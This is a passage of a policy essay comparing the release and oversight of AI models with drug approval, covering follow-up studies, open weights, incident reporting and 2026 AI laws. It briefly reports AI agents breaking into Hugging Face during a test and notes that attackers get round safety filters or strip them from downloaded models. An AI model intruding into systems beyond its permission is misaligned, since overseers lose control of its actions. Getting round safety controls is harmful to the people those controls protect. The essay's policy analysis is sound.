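The study's result came too late to protect anyone from A, because B had replaced it six months earlier. Starting a new study with every release would eventually produce a result every three months, but each result would be about a model three generations old.

The study may still be worth doing if the fault lasts. If each new model has a 90 percent chance of inheriting the fault, there is a 66 percent chance that E still has it when the developer is ready to act. With a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, the figure falls to 6 percent. Long studies therefore suit persistent features, such as a readiness to do pupils' homework for them, and are mostly not worth doing for the quirks of one version. The developer could keep A available to the pupils in the study, but they would be using an outdated model by the end. Drug trials have the same difficulty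 when a better treatment appears halfway through.

### People who adapt and people who never used the model

Attackers learn from a release too. Solaiman points out that malicious users have a history of getting round safety controls. Suppose a filter stops 99 of the 100 attack methods that a developer tries before release. Once the model is out, attackers will find the hundredth, share it and stop using the others, so the filter will do far worse in use than it did in the test. Viruses can also become resistant to a drug, but most side effects don't get worse when patients share information about them. Because attackers adapt, there is a stronger case for monitoring a model in use, since no earlier test can anticipate everything they will try. What the developer learns also goes out of date sooner.

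Patients usually get both the benefits and the side effects of the drugs they take. With AI, the two often fall on different people. For example, an employer might save time by using a model to screen job applicants, while the applicants are harmed by its mistakes. The AI Now Institute calls the employer the "user" and the applicants the "subjects", and notes that subjects often don't know anyone has used AI on them. Those who don't know can't report a problem, so the developer's records show only a satisfied employer. An A/B test based on users' approval would count such a release as a success. Someone would have to look for the harm deliberately, for instance by checking which qualified applicants the model had rejected.

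### When a release cannot be reversed

Developers lose most of their advantages when they release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Solaiman adds that people can weaken or remove a downloaded model's safety controls. In the earlier worked example, early release goes from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of about 2.0 if nobody can ever remove a bad product.

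A developer that plans to release the weights later can also lose control of the timing, as Stability AI did when Stable Diffusion leaked after 12 days. A staged release therefore depends on the developer's security, which is one reason to take Anthropic's recent training delay seriously. According to Lotz, the company wanted the time partly to secure its weights.

One argument for deliberately releasing weights is that outside researchers can examine a downloaded model more thoroughly than a hosted one. A downloaded model also stays the same during the research, which makes it the kind of AI most like a drug in that respect and allows long studies that a hosted model's constant updates make difficult. But the researchers can only warn people about what they find.

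Some harms are too large to learn about by trial and error. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover what was left, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for regulating advanced AI, uses this case to argue for acting before AI causes a similar disaster.

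The 1938 law is an example of institutional learning at its deepest level, and it took more than 100 deaths to bring it about. This learning was possible partly because inspectors could collect the remaining bottles, and because the country's institutions were intact and able to respond. Neither would necessarily be true after someone used a downloaded model to make a biological weapon, or after people lost control of a very capable system.

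Developers have to learn about dangers of that size from tests, near misses and weaker models, but weaker models may not be a good guide. According to *Certified Safe*, the largest version of GPT-2 scored 32 percent on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score 25 percent. By 2024 Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90 percent, about as well as specialists answering questions in their own fields. OpenAI's search for people misusing GPT-2 could reveal little about what they would do with a model that good. A confirmatory drug trial avoids this problem because it usually tests the drug that is on sale.

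### Who judges the answer

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug. The AI Now Institute considers this the agency's strongest power, because companies have most reason to cooperate before they can sell anything. It finds that the FDA's influence drops considerably once a drug is on sale. The early decades of accelerated approval support this, but the burst of withdrawn cancer drug approvals from 2020 shows that a determined regulator can also act after approval. The FDA keeps some leverage because drug companies will need its approval again for their next product.

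An AI developer usually chooses what to study, holds the data and decides whether the result is good enough. The AI Now Institute criticizes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because the company sets the measures and outsiders see little of the process. By contrast, the FDA analyzes a drug company's data itself and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Doctors and insurers provide a further check by declining to prescribe a drug or pay for it, but most chatbot users have nobody to do this for them.

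Developers have good arguments for leading the work themselves. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, whereas the FDA took more than a year just to propose withdrawing Avastin. Developers also have the logs and the weights, and an outsider would need access to millions of private conversations to do the same research. Solaiman accepts that developers probably understand their own systems best, but says that understanding the effects on society takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has.

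Amodei also argues that competition for staff can spread safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that people often join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that other companies become much more interested in the practice when these recruits tell them so. This could well spread practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing risk reports, but it is less likely to improve how a company handles an internal alert that no candidate will hear about. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition has the opposite effect. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

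In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after an earlier Amodei essay, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An executive can be sincere and still stand to gain a great deal from deciding that a model is safe enough.

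Speed, access and expertise are reasons for developers to carry out the studies and make urgent repairs, but not to have the final say. Drug companies also run their own confirmatory trials, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough.

### Proposals for approving AI models

*Certified Safe* describes how a regulator could take on that role, borrowing mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need permission first. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its capabilities will develop during training, and show that its security is adequate. While the model trains, the regulator would list what the company must prove before release, and the company would plan an experiment for each item. The regulator would then check the results, and approval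 would come with limits on the model's use and continuing safety duties.

Each release would then have a question set in advance, unlike most of the AI cases in the previous section. Requiring permission before training also matters, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when a regulator that looked only at finished products would have had no role. *Certified Safe* lists companies' internal use of unapproved models as one of the main difficulties with its plan. It also raises the concerns that regulation could slow innovation and that computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

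The hardest problem is deciding what to test. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for releasing a model safely, or reliable experiments for checking them. The AI Now Institute is even more doubtful about approving general-purpose models. The FDA asks whether a drug works for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and nobody can list all its possible harms in advance. The institute thinks FDA-style approval fits particular applications better, such as a system for screening job applicants. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

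Requiring approval for each application of AI would make both benefit and harm easier to measure. The AI Now Institute wants regulators to ask for evidence of benefit as well, since without it nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking. But someone planning a cyberattack won't apply for approval, so misuse would still have to be addressed at the level of the model.

AI companies have made their own proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risks or who would assess them. Eight days later Anthropic published its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for independent evaluators and for government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposed rules would cover models trained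 with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over AI models after release. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and an independent panel of scientists can alert it to a dangerous one. *Article 93* then allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request. Recalling a downloadable model would still leave existing copies in use.

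Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading this duty broadly, in line with its purpose, and notes that official guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its physical infrastructure among reportable incidents. How far the duty extends beyond such breaches is still debatable.

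The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and education. Providers of these systems will have to collect data on how they perform in use. This is the nearest thing in AI law to a required follow-up study, although the provider designs it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of these rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* says that other high-risk systems must comply by 2028.

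Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. Providers are meant to monitor whether their systems meet the Act's requirements, but most of those requirements are on hold, so it isn't clear how much the monitoring achieves.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before they release a powerful new model, a report on their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risk of a catastrophe,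 defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not apply to the reports.

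| Law | In force in December 2026 | Study after release | Incident reports | Who can have the product withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA accelerated approval | Yes | Yes, with an agreed question and deadline | Yes | The FDA |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | No fixed study, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Yes | The Commission, by a request backed by fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly not until 2027 or 2028 | Monitoring that the provider designs | Yes | National authorities |
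| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, within 15 days | No such power in the law |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, within 72 hours | No such power in the law |

The state laws therefore rely on reports, which, like reports of drug side effects, are likely to miss a small rise in a common problem. They also set a high threshold for reporting. New York's critical incidents include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that kills or injures someone. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and the early warnings on the agents' message board, which were the most worth learning from, involved no harm to anyone.

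New York has reasonable grounds for keeping the reports confidential, because developers may report more frankly in private and the details of a flaw could help attackers. But confidentiality also prevents other developers and researchers from learning from the reports. As a partial remedy, Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the state share them with other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

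The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair objection to writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one to requiring each developer to name its own question and deadline, since those could change with every model. New York may go further, as its governor has said the state could later require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

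### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a much stronger law, whose main parts Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until they sell it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do in banks, and the government could stop a release or even a training run. The law would also make the 60- to 90-day wait compulsory.

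This would give somebody outside the company the power to act on a bad result, which the American state laws do not. It would do less to settle what to look for. Amodei's waiting period specifies only a length of time, without a main question like that of a confirmatory drug trial. For the wait to serve as follow-up, the law would have to say what the evaluators should examine during those weeks and which findings would extend it. Even then, the wait would be too short for a study like the one of pupils.

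OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on AI capabilities and for developers to prove their safeguards before going further. Parekh notes that the essay includes no role for government and no means of enforcement.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that testing and auditing are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can easily absorb, but that they would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses are building (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

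Drug regulation partly supports this worry. The AI Now Institute, which favours strong regulation, describes the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. High thresholds would address much of the objection, and those in Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly all start-ups. But VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter. Exempting those models would leave out the ones nobody can recall, while covering them would impose the cost Sacks warns about.

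Regulators and evaluators can also become dependent on the companies they judge. The FDA pays for part of its work with fees from drug companies, which the AI Now Institute regards as a significant weakness. An AI company that chose and paid its own evaluator would have even more influence. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators with no financial ties to the company and by using a rating and assignment system so that companies can't pick the most lenient evaluator.
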